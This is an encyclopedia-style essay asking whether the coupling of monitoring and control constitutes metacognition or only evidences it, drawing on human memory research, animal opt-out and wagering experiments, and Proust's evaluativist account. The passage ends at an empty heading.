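# Monitoring and control in metacognition: is their coupling what metacognition consists in, or only evidence for it?

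## Monitoring, control and the two readings of their connection

Metacognition is cognition about cognition. A student who rereads a page because she notices that she has not understood it relies on metacognition, as does a witness who declines to name someone whose face he only half remembers. Psychologists usually distinguish two components. Monitoring is a process that carries information about how well a cognitive activity, such as reading or remembering, is going or will go. Control is a change that a system makes to its own cognitive activity, such as starting, stopping, carrying on, withholding an answer or seeking help. In ordinary life the two occur together. Koriat (2000) gives the example of a feeling of knowing, the sense that a fact one cannot currently recall is still in memory. The feeling signals that the fact is worth searching for.

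Monitoring and control are coupled when control depends on monitoring in this way, so that a different assessment would have led to a different action. Some researchers regard this coupling as part of what metacognition is. Others hold that metacognition consists in representing one's own mental states, and that control gives an observer behavioural evidence of it. The disagreement matters little for adult humans, who can describe their own minds, but more for animals, infants and computer programs. Both views grew out of research on human memory between 1960 and 1990.

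### Feedback loops and feelings of knowing

Behaviourist psychology had treated the reflex arc, in which a stimulus produces a response, as the basic unit of behaviour. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) replaced it with a loop they called a TOTE unit, for "test, operate, test, exit". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the system compares its present state with its goal state, acts to reduce any discrepancy, and compares again. It repeats this until the discrepancy is gone, then exits, and another unit takes over.

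Someone hammering a nail follows such a loop, checking the nail after each blow. So does someone memorising a telephone number, who covers the number, tries to recite it, reads it again after a mistake and puts the paper away after a success. The loop has the same structure in both cases, although only the memoriser is testing her own memory. This shared structure later caused problems for attempts to define metacognition by the loop.

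Hart (1965) reported the first experiments on the feeling of knowing in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, testing one group of 22 people and another of 16. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) describe the procedure in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*. Hart asked people general-information questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For each question they failed to answer, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test, in which the alternatives for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The predictions were fairly accurate, so people could tell, to some extent, which of the answers they could not produce were still in memory.

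Dozens of experiments followed, and by 1984 the standard finding was that such predictions are reliably better than chance and far from perfect. Part of the imperfection lies in the test. A person who has no idea which planet is largest may still guess Jupiter, or arrive at it by ruling out the others. In an experiment of their own with 32 students, Nelson and colleagues measured accuracy with a statistic called gamma. It takes every pair of questions of which the person recognised one answer and missed the other. If C is the number of pairs in which the recognised item had the stronger feeling of knowing, and D the number in which it had the weaker, then

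G = (C − D) / (C + D),

so that 1 means perfect ordering and 0 means chance. The students averaged 0.29.

Hart's subjects only reported their feelings of knowing, but Hart still discussed how such feelings could be useful, since a memory that sometimes fails to store or retrieve things works more efficiently if something keeps track of its contents. The 1984 experiments came closer to showing such a use. The stronger people's feeling of knowing for a missing answer, the longer they had searched before giving up, though only when they gave no answer rather than a wrong guess. This correlation suggests that the feeling prolonged the search, but the students made their judgments after they had finished searching, so a long search may instead have strengthened the feeling.

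### Knowledge about cognition and regulation of cognition

The vocabulary came from developmental psychology. In *First discussant's comment*, Flavell (1971) asked what develops when a child's memory develops. Part of his answer was the "intelligent monitoring and knowledge of these storage and retrieval operations", which he suggested calling "metamemory". He later formed "metacognition" in the same way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Flavell drew an analogy with "metalanguage", a term from logic, though the philosopher Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, treats that origin only as a possibility. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that one cannot define truth for a formal language within that language. Defining it requires a second language, the metalanguage, that can describe the symbols and rules of the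 first.

A metalanguage describes a language without acting on it. If metacognition relates to cognition in the same way, it is a description of one's own mind, and whether anyone acts on that description is a separate question. Flavell's definitions differed on this point. In 1976, in a passage that EBSCO quotes in its overview of the field, he defined metacognition as knowledge of one's own cognitive processes together with the "active monitoring and consequent regulation and orchestration of these processes". In 1979 he described it more narrowly as "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena".

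Others divided the subject in the same way. LearnLab quotes a 1983 phrase from Ann Brown and colleagues, "one's knowledge and control of the domain cognition", which simply joins the two. The developmental psychologist Schneider took metamemory to be knowledge about storage and retrieval that a person could put into words. He then examined how well it predicts what people do when they have something to remember, which presupposes that a person can have the knowledge without using it.

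In its review of definitions, *From the general to the situated* (Georghiades, 2004) recounts that by 1987 Brown was calling metacognition a "many-headed monster". It also quotes Franz Weinert, who found it easy to say that metacognitions are thoughts about thoughts but hard to apply this to cases. One of the difficulties Weinert listed was "whether metacognitive knowledge must be utilized", and the present dispute is largely about that question.

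Who counts as having metacognition also depends on how it is defined. On the usual understanding, knowing what one knows requires a concept of knowledge, so psychologists in Flavell's tradition expected no metacognition before about age five, when children begin to attribute mental states to themselves. Regulating one's remembering may not require that concept. Proust warns that defining metacognition as second-order uses wording to settle a question that experiments should decide. The same warning applies to anyone who includes regulation in the definition and treats the question as settled.

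### Nelson and Narens's two levels

Most later researchers adopted the framework that Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. It splits cognitive processes into an object level, where remembering or learning happens, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. The names again come from logic, from David Hilbert's metamathematics and Rudolf Carnap's metalanguage. The idea that the meta level needs a model comes from the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who demonstrated that a system must model a changing process to steer it towards a goal. The framework therefore combines description, which is what a metalanguage is used for, with regulation by a feedback loop.

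Nelson and Narens compare the two flows of information between the levels to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Monitoring, like listening, carries information from the object level to the meta level, where it updates the model of the object level. Control, like speaking, carries information the other way and starts, continues or ends an activity at the object level. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level.

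When a man sees an acquaintance and cannot think of her name, he quickly gets a rough feeling of whether he knows it, faster than he could have recalled the name. If the feeling is strong enough, he begins to search. The search runs automatically, but he chooses the cues, such as where they last met or the letters of the alphabet one by one. If nothing comes to mind, this new information about how the search is going may weaken his feeling of knowing. He tries again if the feeling is still above a certain threshold and he thinks the name is worth more effort; otherwise he gives up. If a name does come to mind, he says it aloud only if his confidence in it meets a separate threshold. The feeling of knowing and the confidence are part of monitoring, while starting the search, persisting, giving up and keeping quiet are part of control.

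An observer would have trouble inferring the man's feelings from his behaviour alone, because his behaviour also depends on his thresholds. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which marijuana made people more willing to offer wrong answers without changing how often they recalled the right ones. Control can also fall well short of its aim. When Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it later, the students recalled only 49 per cent of the items.

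Monitoring can fail even when a person's judgments are consistent. In their first experiments, Nelson and Narens tested people on pairs of numbers and words they had seen once, and found that feeling-of-knowing judgments were highly consistent but barely predicted recognition. They compared their subjects' view of their own memories to the image in a fun-house mirror. In later work, the judgments became informative only when people had learned the items well enough to recall them at least once. A consistent and sincere report about one's own mind may therefore carry no information about it, in which case it is not monitoring in the sense defined above.

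Nelson and Narens's framework is often read as making control part of metacognition, and their opening diagram encourages this. It shows the full two-way mechanism beside some defective ones, including one in which the upper component receives information about the lower but cannot act on it. But Nelson and Narens give no argument that such a system lacks metacognition. They call monitoring logically independent of control, and their research programme measures the two separately, monitoring mainly by people's reports and control by outcomes such as time spent studying. How far one drives the other is therefore an empirical question. Later authors have kept both readings without choosing between them. In *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung define metacognition as monitoring and controlling one's thoughts, gloss it as thinking about thinking, and describe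 the Nelson and Narens model as a regulatory loop that contains higher-order representations.

### Part of metacognition, or evidence of it

On the constitutive reading, the coupling of monitoring and control is part of what metacognition is, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. A system without the coupling therefore has no metacognition. On the evidential reading, metacognition is metarepresentation, a representation of a representation, here of one's own mental state. Control is only evidence for it, so we could find no control and still attribute metacognition on other grounds, as a doctor may diagnose an infection in a patient without a fever.

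These readings are easy to confuse because both make control important. The constitutive reading makes the coupling necessary for metacognition, meaning that nothing has metacognition without it. It need not make the coupling sufficient. It can allow that something has the coupling but lacks metacognition, just as a six-year-old girl is unmarried but not a bachelor. A condition can also be necessary without being part of what something consists in. Every bachelor has a heart, but having a heart is not part of being a bachelor. Someone who favours the evidential reading could therefore accept that every creature with metacognition also controls its thinking, perhaps because self-knowledge that guided nothing would be useless to it, and still deny that its metacognition consists in that control.

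Good evidence is a matter of degree, and it depends on the alternatives. Control is evidence of metarepresentation only so far as

P(control | metarepresentation) > P(control | no metarepresentation),

and the larger the ratio of the first probability to the second, the stronger the evidence. If a creature would behave in the same way on the strength of representations of the world and the task alone (a first-order explanation), the ratio is close to one and the behaviour settles little. The point became pressing with opt-out tests, in which an animal may decline a difficult trial, since an animal cannot supplement its choices with a report.

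The two readings disagree about the spy. If it represents the mental states of the system it belongs to, that system has metacognition on the evidential reading, though an outside observer might never find out, but not on the constitutive reading. Hart's subjects look at first like spies, since the experiment gave them nothing to control, yet it would be odd to conclude that they had no metacognition while they made their predictions. A defender of the constitutive reading can answer that the requirement applies to the capacity and not to each use of it, and that feelings of knowing are the sort of thing that ordinarily guides a search, even if an experimenter doesn't allow one. That answer seems fair, but it makes whether a given judgment is metacognitive depend on what the same system would do in other circumstances, which researchers would then have to find out.

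The constitutive reading owes much of its appeal to the triviality objection, which says that a proposed criterion for metacognition fails if systems that nobody would credit with metacognition meet it. Information about how well a process is going is very common. The time a search has taken carries some, and so does the probability that a spam filter attaches to its verdict. If carrying such information were enough, the filter would have metacognition. Requiring control seemed to answer the objection because a system would also have to use the information to change what it does.

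Yet feedback loops are common too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the philosopher Jennifer Nagel's objection that if unconscious prediction and adjustment suffice for metacognition, it is hard to see why keeping one's balance should not count. Balance involves tightly coupled monitoring and control. Those who accept metacognition without metarepresentation reply that metacognition assesses the quality of activities that aim at information, such as remembering or categorising, and that it works through conscious feelings. Both parts of the reply add conditions on what a system monitors and how, and neither requires more control.

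## Animal experiments in which control was the only available sign

Hart could ask people whether they would recognise an answer, but a monkey cannot say how sure it is. Psychologists who wanted to know whether animals assess their own perception or memory therefore gave them a decision to make about a test. An animal might decline the test, bet on its answer, or wait for a reward that only a right answer would bring. These decisions are a form of control, and if the animal made them well, the psychologists inferred monitoring, meaning that the animal had information about how well it was doing.

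The first subject was a bottlenosed dolphin, which J. David Smith and colleagues tested in 1995. Hampton (2009) describes the experiment in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed the left paddle if the tone was at 2,100 hertz or the right paddle if it was from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz. Pressing a third paddle swapped the trial for an easy one, with a tone of 1,200 hertz. The dolphin seldom used the third paddle after low tones, but used it increasingly often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where its accuracy fell.

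### The opt-out test

Many later experiments were opt-out tests, in which declining a trial earns a smaller but safer reward. Foote and Crystal ran one with rats in 2007, which Crystal describes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019). The rat first heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, which it had to classify as short (under 4 seconds) or long (over 4 seconds). Noises close to 4 seconds, such as 3.62 and 4.42, were hard to classify, and noises of 2 and 8 seconds were easy. Then two holes lit up, and the rat put its nose into one to take the test or into the other to decline it. If it took the test, two levers appeared. Pressing the correct lever earned six food pellets and pressing the wrong one earned none, while declining the test earned three for certain. On some trials only the first hole lit up, and the rat had to take the test.

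These forced trials show how an animal performs when it cannot decline the test. An animal that declines when it does not know the answer should decline more often as the task gets harder. It should also be more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, because the forced ones include tests it would have declined. The rats showed both patterns, and their accuracy fell more steeply with difficulty on forced tests than on chosen ones. The higher accuracy on chosen tests matters because pigeons have repeatedly declined hard trials more often without doing any better on the trials they accepted.

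The payoffs also affect what the animal does. If p is the rat's chance of pressing the right lever, taking the test yields 6p pellets on average, so declining yields more only when p is below one half. But a rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time, so declining would never increase its average number of pellets, however little it knew. The rats did decline, so something besides information about their chances must have influenced them, most obviously a preference for a sure reward. The same difficulty arose with Nelson and Narens's man with the forgotten name, since his behaviour depended on his thresholds as well as on his feelings.

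### Monkeys that declined and monkeys that bet

Foote and Crystal had adapted their design from Hampton's 2001 study of memory in two rhesus monkeys, which according to Crystal became the field's gold standard. Each monkey saw a clip-art image on a touch screen. After a delay, it could take or decline a memory test, in which it had to pick out that image among others. A right answer earned a favourite food, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive food for certain. Hampton had lengthened the delay until the monkeys scored between chance and perfection, since a monkey that always remembered would have no reason to decline. Both monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they could not decline.

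Hampton then ran some trials with no image before the delay, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test that followed. On other trials he varied the length of the delay, and they declined more often after long delays. This second result was less clear, because one of the two monkeys declined more after long delays but did no better on the tests it accepted. Shea and Heyes, in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, therefore base their argument on "at least one rhesus macaque".

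In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers instead of declining questions. The monkey answered a question and then, before learning whether it was right, staked a large or small number of on-screen tokens that periodically earned it food. The monkeys learned to stake more after right answers than after wrong ones on perceptual tasks, and they continued to do so when the experimenters gave them a memory task instead. The new task used different pictures and tested a different ability, so what they had learned was not a rule about particular pictures.

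### A learner that only compares payoffs

A year later, in 2008, Smith and colleagues, whose work had done most to establish the field, published another explanation, a simple model that produces both traces without any assessment of the animal's own mind. In the model, each stimulus evokes a tendency to make each of the two ordinary responses, strongest for the easiest stimuli. The tendency to decline is weak but constant, because declining always brings some reward. The model makes the response with the strongest tendency, so it declines in the middle of the range, where the other two tendencies are weak. Crystal writes that this paper persuaded him that his rats' results did not show metacognition.

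Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, in *Metacognition in animals* (2009), reached the same conclusion with a model built from standard assumptions about learning and reward. Their learner perceives each noise with some error, so that a noise of a given length sometimes seems longer and sometimes shorter. From experience it has learned how often each lever pays off after a noise that seems to last x seconds. Applied to the rats' task, the expected payoffs are

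short lever: P(short | x) · 6^c

long lever: P(long | x) · 6^c

declining: 3^c

and the learner takes whichever is highest. The exponent c describes its attitude to risk. If c is 1, six pellets are worth exactly twice as much as three. If c is lower they are worth less than that, and the sure reward becomes more attractive.

The learner declines when the better lever's chance of being right is below (1/2)^c. The rats' behaviour fitted best with c = 0.46, which puts this threshold at about 73 per cent. With the best-fitting amount of perceptual error, and with all durations equally common, the learner then declines whenever a noise seems to last between roughly 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. A 3.62-second noise seems to fall in that range about 48 per cent of the time and a 2-second noise about 12 per cent, so the learner declines more often on hard trials. It is also more accurate when it has a choice.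 It classifies the 3.62-second noise correctly about 60 per cent of the time on forced tests and about 66 per cent on tests it accepts, because it has declined the trials on which the noise seemed close to the dividing line.

The fit was imperfect because the model predicted better performance on chosen tests at every duration, whereas the rats showed it only at the hardest. Jozefowiez and colleagues point out that this made the model look more metacognitive than the rats.

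The model fit the data from Hampton's monkeys less well. When Jozefowiez and colleagues treated a fading memory as an increasingly blurred perception, the model declined more often as the delay grew but less often at still longer delays, which the monkeys had not done. They fixed this by letting the model also use elapsed time, since tests after long delays earn little reward. That would explain the monkey whose accuracy did not improve. It does not explain why the monkeys declined when they had seen no image, because elapsed time alone gives no reason to treat those trials differently. According to Crystal, a version of Smith and colleagues' model does explain this. In that version, the strength of a memory trace competes with a constant tendency to decline, and with no image there is no trace to compete. Le Pelley's 2012 model, which uses only basic principles of associative learning, reproduces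 the rat data, Hampton's monkey data and the results of several other designs.

Smith and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by no longer rewarding the decline response directly and by delaying and shuffling the rewards for the main task. Crystal reports that Smith and colleagues' own 2008 model can also explain those results. Jozefowiez and colleagues object to removing the reward for declining. If a quiz pays 100 dollars for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and declining also pays nothing, even someone who knows that she doesn't know the answer should guess.

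The transfer from perception to memory in Kornell and colleagues' monkeys is harder to explain with the payoff learner. That model can carry a response over to a new task only if the stimuli in the two tasks are similar in some respect, and Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that it may fail here. They add that such a failure would count only against their model, and that another model without metacognition might succeed. They argue that evidence of metacognition would have to come from a working model of metacognition that predicts the data better than its rivals, and none existed. Ten years later Crystal was still asking for one. The demand is fair, though research on human metacognition has seldom had to meet it.

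### Hampton's conditions

Hampton's review took a more practical approach and asked which explanations each experimental design excludes. It sets four conditions on the structure of a test:

1. The animal must do something that the experimenter can score for accuracy or efficiency. Otherwise nobody could tell a good self-assessment from a bad one.
2. The scores must vary. If the animal is always right, its choices have nothing to track.
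3. There must be a second observable behaviour, such as declining or betting, from which to infer monitoring. Doing badly on hard trials is not by itself a sign that the animal knows it is doing badly.
4. The experimenter must show that the two behaviours are correlated, which excludes an animal that declines at random or out of laziness. The best way is to manipulate what the animal knows, as in the trials without an image.

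An animal that meets all four has metacognition in Hampton's broad sense, which covers adaptive control of cognition by any mechanism. Both the dolphin and the payoff learner meet them. Hampton therefore describes three mechanisms that an experimenter must rule out before concluding that the animal relies on access to its own cognitive states.

Animals may learn that certain cues in the environment go with failure. The dolphin, for instance, could have learned to press the third paddle after tones near 2,100 hertz simply because its other responses to those tones had earned few rewards. To rule this out, experimenters change the stimuli and check whether the animal still declines the difficult trials straight away. Animals may also use their own behaviour as a cue. An animal that does not know the answer tends to hesitate, and it could learn to decline whenever it has hesitated. Making the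 animal decide before it sees the test largely rules this out, because it has not yet had a question to hesitate over.

The last mechanism is competition between responses. In one experiment, monkeys faced several opaque tubes, one of which held food, and could bend down to look inside before choosing. They looked mostly when they had not seen the experimenter hide the food. They may have known when they were ignorant, or a monkey that knew where the food was may simply have reached for it before looking. Giving the monkeys the chance to look and the chance to choose at separate times excludes the second explanation. Hampton rated the main studies as follows.

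| Study | Environmental cues | The animal's own behaviour as a cue | Competition between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin and tones, 1995 | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys and tubes, 2004 | unlikely | unlikely | possible |
| Rats and noises, 2007 | possible | unlikely | excluded |
| Monkeys betting, 2007 | excluded | possible | excluded |
| Monkeys declining memory tests, 2001 | excluded | unlikely | excluded |

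The second objection could apply to the betting monkeys because they bet after answering. They answered more slowly when they were wrong and bet less after slow answers, so they may have based their bets on how quickly they had answered. The transfer between tasks does not rule this out, because harder trials bring slower answers in both perception and memory tasks.

Hampton calls all three mechanisms public, since they use information that an observer could use equally well. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can say yes because you know your own expertise and what six-year-olds ask, but your friend could have predicted your success about as well. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and only you can see whether the attempt succeeds. Hampton tentatively concluded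 that the monkeys in the 2001 study had probably relied on private information of this kind. His tests had ruled out environmental cues and competition between responses, and made it unlikely that the monkeys were using their own behaviour as a cue, though he admitted that his list of mechanisms was probably incomplete. By 2019 he was more confident that some monkey metacognition rests on "introspection of private mental states".

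### Rats that waited for their reward

Neuroscientists instead tried to calculate how confident an animal ought to be on each trial and looked for that quantity in its brain and behaviour. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort mixtures of odours into two categories, and made the task harder by using mixtures closer to the boundary between them. The firing of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked the rats' confidence. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this firing was unrelated to how often the rats had recently received rewards, which is evidence against the idea that the neurons were merely responding to a run of successes or failures. In Medical Xpress' *Study shows that laboratory rats calculate* (2008), Kepecs said that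 estimating confidence is a basic part of making decisions, and suggested that most kinds of animals can probably do it.

An opt-out test never yields both an answer and a measure of confidence on the same trial, because an animal that declines gives no answer. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, therefore measured how long ten rats would wait for their reward. A rat sniffed a mixture of two odours, in proportions from 20:80 to 80:20, and had to go to the left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. If it chose correctly, a drop of water arrived after 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, nothing happened, and the rat eventually gave up and started another trial. The experimenters withheld the water on 10 to 15 per cent of correct trials, because its arrival would have ended the wait before the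 rat gave up.

How long should a rat wait? Suppose it begins with confidence C that it chose correctly. The longer it goes without water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly, so the rate at which it can expect water falls. It should leave when that rate drops below κ, the rate at which it could earn water by starting new trials. With delays that follow an exponential distribution with time constant τ, the best waiting time is

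WT = τ · ln[ C/(1 − C) · (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ].

In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. If κτ were 0.2, a rat with 60 per cent confidence should wait about 2.7 seconds, and a rat with 90 per cent confidence about 5.4 seconds.

Lak and colleagues calculated C from how far the rat's noisy perception of the mixture lay from the 50:50 boundary, and the rats' waiting times fitted the predictions. Rats that waited longer were more often right, even when the mixture was the same. Easier mixtures led to longer waits after right answers but shorter waits after wrong ones. The calculation predicts the shorter waits because a rat misjudges an easy mixture only if it perceives it as lying on the wrong side of the boundary. That takes a large perceptual error, which usually carries the perception only just across, so the rat tends to have low confidence.

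The rats waited for different lengths of time after the same odour, so a rule linking waiting to particular odours could not have produced these results. They also sniffed for about as long whether the mixture was easy or hard, so hesitation was not much use as a cue. When the experimenters inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats sorted odours as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer reflected their confidence properly.

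### Private information and mental states

The waiting times are good evidence that information private to the animal regulates its behaviour. A rat's waiting time was a better predictor of whether it was right on a given trial than the mixture it had smelled and its usual accuracy with that mixture. The extra information came from variation in the rat's own perception. Hampton's experiments with monkeys provide weaker evidence for a similar conclusion about memory.

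These results don't show that the animals represented their own mental states. A signal that keeps a rat at the port might mean that the rat has probably judged correctly, but it might equally mean that water will probably arrive. The second explanation is first-order, since it refers only to the world and the task, and it predicts the same waiting times. The psychologist Josef Perner has similarly argued that animals may be responding to the difficulty of a task and not to their own uncertainty.

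The payoff learner raises the same question. Jozefowiez and colleagues say that it lacks metacognition, which they define as the ability to perceive one's own mental states and cognitive processes. But the expected payoff of its better lever is the probability that this lever is right multiplied by the value of the reward, and Lak and colleagues call that probability confidence. So the learner has information about its chance of success, and it declines when that chance is too low. Someone who thinks metacognition consists in the coupling of monitoring and control could accept the model as an account of how rats are metacognitive. The model is a rival to metacognitive explanations only for someone who thinks metacognition requires metarepresentation.

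Hampton's term "introspection" covers mechanisms of very different sophistication, so it does not settle the matter. At one extreme, a monkey recalls the occasion on which it saw the image, while at the other it has only an indicator that some memory is present, without knowing what the memory contains. Hampton adds that such a private cue may come to control behaviour by the same rules of learning as a light or a sound, so an animal could be using private information and still be learning by association. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports growing agreement that many of the animal results show procedural metacognition, in which an animal evaluates and regulates its cognition without concepts of mental states.

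Evidence from the brain does not decide between these interpretations either. If one circuit made the decision and another used it to estimate confidence, that would at least resemble a representation of a representation. The inactivation experiment suggests some such separation in rats. In monkeys, however, Kiani and Shadlen found in 2009 that neurons in the parietal cortex that represent a decision about moving dots also encode confidence in it. Their task sometimes offered what *Metacognition in human decision-making* calls a "sure bet". *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) accepts that the inactivation results point to "some form of second-order computation" but notes that it may be automatic, and that animals may acquire it through simple learning from reward.

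The choice of reading also affects what we can conclude about the inactivated rats. They may have lost their estimate of confidence, or they may still have had it somewhere in the brain but been unable to use it to decide how long to wait. On the constitutive reading, their metacognition in this task was damaged in either case, because the coupling was. On the evidential reading, the two cases differ, provided that the estimate represented a mental state in the first place, but we cannot tell from the waiting times alone which one occurred.

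## Metacognition as self-evaluation that regulates thought

The philosopher Joëlle Proust has developed the fullest version of the view that metacognition consists in evaluating and regulating one's own thinking. This version began with a short comment on the animal experiments, *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003), in which Proust argued that it does not. On this account, metacognition requires only "process-reflexivity", meaning that the system carrying out a task monitors feedback from its own activity through quantitative cues, such as how long the activity is taking. People can also describe this in mental terms, as being unsure, because they have a theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to themselves and others), but Proust holds that metacognition doesn't require such a description.

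Proust developed the view in an article in 2007, a book in 2013 and several later papers. The book calls it evaluativism and contrasts it with attributivism, the view that metacognition is attributing mental states to oneself. Evaluativists accept that adults often use concepts such as belief and knowledge to judge their own minds. But they hold that adults, infants and some animals share a procedural metacognition that doesn't need such concepts.

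### Starting a task to find out whether one can do it

Suppose someone cannot recall a name but feels that she knows it. Proust's blog post *How does metacognition work?* considers how that feeling might arise. She might look inward and find the name there, much as Descartes thought we intuit that an idea is clear and distinct. She might infer what she knows from her sensations and background beliefs, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds. Or she might have no access to the stored name and rely on how the search is going, which is the account Proust defends.

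The main evidence for this view comes from Koriat's work on memory. People can have a strong feeling of knowing because fragments of an answer come to mind, and wrong fragments produce the feeling as well as right ones. If the feeling came from direct access to the answer in memory, wrong fragments would not produce it. Koriat concluded that the feeling depends on "vehicle information", which is about the process that carries a thought rather than the thought's content. It includes how many alternatives a question brings to mind, how long the first one takes to arrive and how long the whole search takes. For example, a word that is slower than usual to come to mind will probably not be recalled, whatever the word is.

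Proust finds the same kinds of cue in recordings from single neurons in animals making perceptual decisions: the latency of the activity (how soon it begins), its intensity and its coherence. High firing rates in some groups of neurons go with performance near chance, and activity that stays incoherent predicts failure. But process is harder to distinguish from content here than in a memory search. The firing of Kiani and Shadlen's parietal neurons, for instance, was both about the moving dots and a cue to success.

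Because such cues arise only while an activity is under way, a person has to begin a task to find out whether she can do it. Proust calls this activity-dependence and, in an interview with Richard Marshall, uses it against attributivism. I can attribute knowledge of Portuguese to a colleague without trying to speak Portuguese. If evaluating my own memory were the same kind of attribution, it is not obvious why I should have to start remembering first. An attributivist can fairly reply that the attempt supplies the evidence for the attribution. Activity-dependence concerns where the information comes from, and it does not settle whether the resulting evaluation is a feeling or a judgment about oneself.

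Metacognitive illusions are better evidence that metacognition relies heavily on feelings. People are more inclined to judge a sentence true if it appears in a larger font, because it is easier to read, and correcting them has only a temporary effect. Proust's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment by Nussinson and Koriat (2008) in which people predicted how easy anagrams would be for someone who had not seen them before. An anagram feels easy to anyone who knows the solution. People could allow for this when they gave the judgment their full attention, but not while doing something else at the same time, so the misleading feeling evidently persisted even though they knew its cause.

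### From cues to decisions

On Proust's account, which follows Koriat's, noetic feelings connect the cues to decisions. Unconscious processes register the cues and produce a conscious feeling of knowing, difficulty or being right, based on what has accompanied success or failure in the past. The person then acts on the feeling. Its valence (pleasant or unpleasant) reflects the chance of success and makes her want to carry on or stop, and its intensity determines how much effort she puts in. Curiosity and feelings of knowing come before a cognitive action, confusion comes during it, and the feeling of being right comes at the end.

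Proust argues that feelings regulate thought better than a judgment such as "I will probably fail" because they come in degrees, as sensible allocation of effort requires, and because conscious feelings let the mind compare a doubtful memory with, say, hunger or danger on a common scale. The claim about consciousness is less secure. The psychologist Lynn Reder and colleagues argue that unconscious signals can control thinking too, and there is evidence of metacognitive control in people with blindsight, who respond to things they do not consciously see. Proust grants that the question is difficult. It matters little for the coupling of monitoring and control, since an unconscious signal could connect them equally well.

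The connection has to be learned. Proust divides this learning into steps. For example, a student who takes vocabulary quizzes learns roughly how well she does on quizzes of this kind (calibration). She learns to tell the words she will get right from those she will get wrong (resolution). She also sets a criterion for how sure she must be before she answers, given the penalty for a mistake. Rewards directly affect only the criterion. When experimenters changed the payoffs in memory tests, people chose to answer more or fewer questions, but still ranked the items in the same order of confidence.

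Calibration and resolution depend on feedback that the activity itself generates. In one model that Proust cites, the learning signal is a confidence prediction error,

δ = c − c̄,

where c is the current level of confidence and c̄ is the level to expect, a running average over earlier occasions and how they turned out. The formula has the same form as the prediction errors in ordinary models of learning from reward, with confidence in place of the reward.

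Proust uses this division to answer the objection that animals in opt-out tests merely compare payoffs. In 2014 Zakrzewski and colleagues had monkeys classify displays as sparse or dense. The monkeys collected an on-screen token for each right answer and lost all their collected tokens if they answered wrongly. Before classifying a display, a monkey could cash in its tokens, which caused a tedious delay, but it still had to classify the display afterwards. The monkeys cashed in mostly when they were uncertain. Since they still had to classify the difficult displays, they cannot have cashed in simply to avoid them.

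The experiment excludes avoidance, but it does not exclude a learner that compares payoffs. If a monkey holds n tokens, has a chance p of classifying the display correctly and dislikes the delay as much as losing k tokens, it does better to cash in whenever

(1 − p) · n > k.

A payoff learner would follow this rule. Brain recordings separate the two quantities more clearly. Proust cites the orbitofrontal neurons in Kepecs's rats and also activity in the frontopolar cortex of monkeys. The frontopolar activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones before the monkeys received feedback, and it did not vary with reward.

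### The two accumulators

Proust's 2013 book proposes a mechanism for this. Psychologists have long modelled quick decisions with pairs of accumulators, which are counters that add up evidence until they reach a threshold. Proust's model adds a level that works on the difference between the confidence an agent expects to have and the confidence it actually has. The following example, with invented numbers, applies a model of this kind to a monkey judging whether a display is sparse or dense.

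1. One counter collects evidence that the display is sparse and another collects evidence that it is dense. The evidence is noisy, so both rise.
2. The counter that first reaches the threshold, say 10, settles the answer.
3. The gap between the counters at that moment gives the monkey's confidence. A race that ends 10 to 2 leaves a gap of 8, and one that ends 10 to 9 leaves a gap of 1.
4. The second level compares the gap with the one to expect in this task. If the monkey usually finishes with a gap of 5, a gap of 1 is a shortfall of 4. One further counter adds up such shortfalls and another adds up the surpluses.
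5. If the shortfalls mount up, the system raises the threshold at the first level, so that the monkey gathers more evidence before it answers. If the surpluses mount up, it lowers the threshold and the monkey answers faster. Where the monkey may decline a trial, a large shortfall leads it to do so.

The gap in step 3 carries information about how the decision is going, and the comparison in step 4 connects that information to the changes in step 5, which are control. Nothing in the sequence represents a decision as a decision or a belief as a belief. The gap is not specific to sparse and dense displays. A monkey that has learned to decline after close races could do the same in a memory test, which would help explain why Kornell and colleagues' monkeys carried their betting over from perception to memory.

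On their own, the first-level counters closely resemble two competing beliefs about the display, and some philosophers have explained the animal results that way. An animal that half believes the display is sparse and half believes it is dense needs only a rule for handling the conflict, such as "decline". Proust concedes that this explanation fits the early experiments but argues that later ones exclude it. If that is right, the account depends mostly on the comparison in step 4, because the competing-beliefs explanation leaves it out.

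### How feeling sure differs from representing that one is sure

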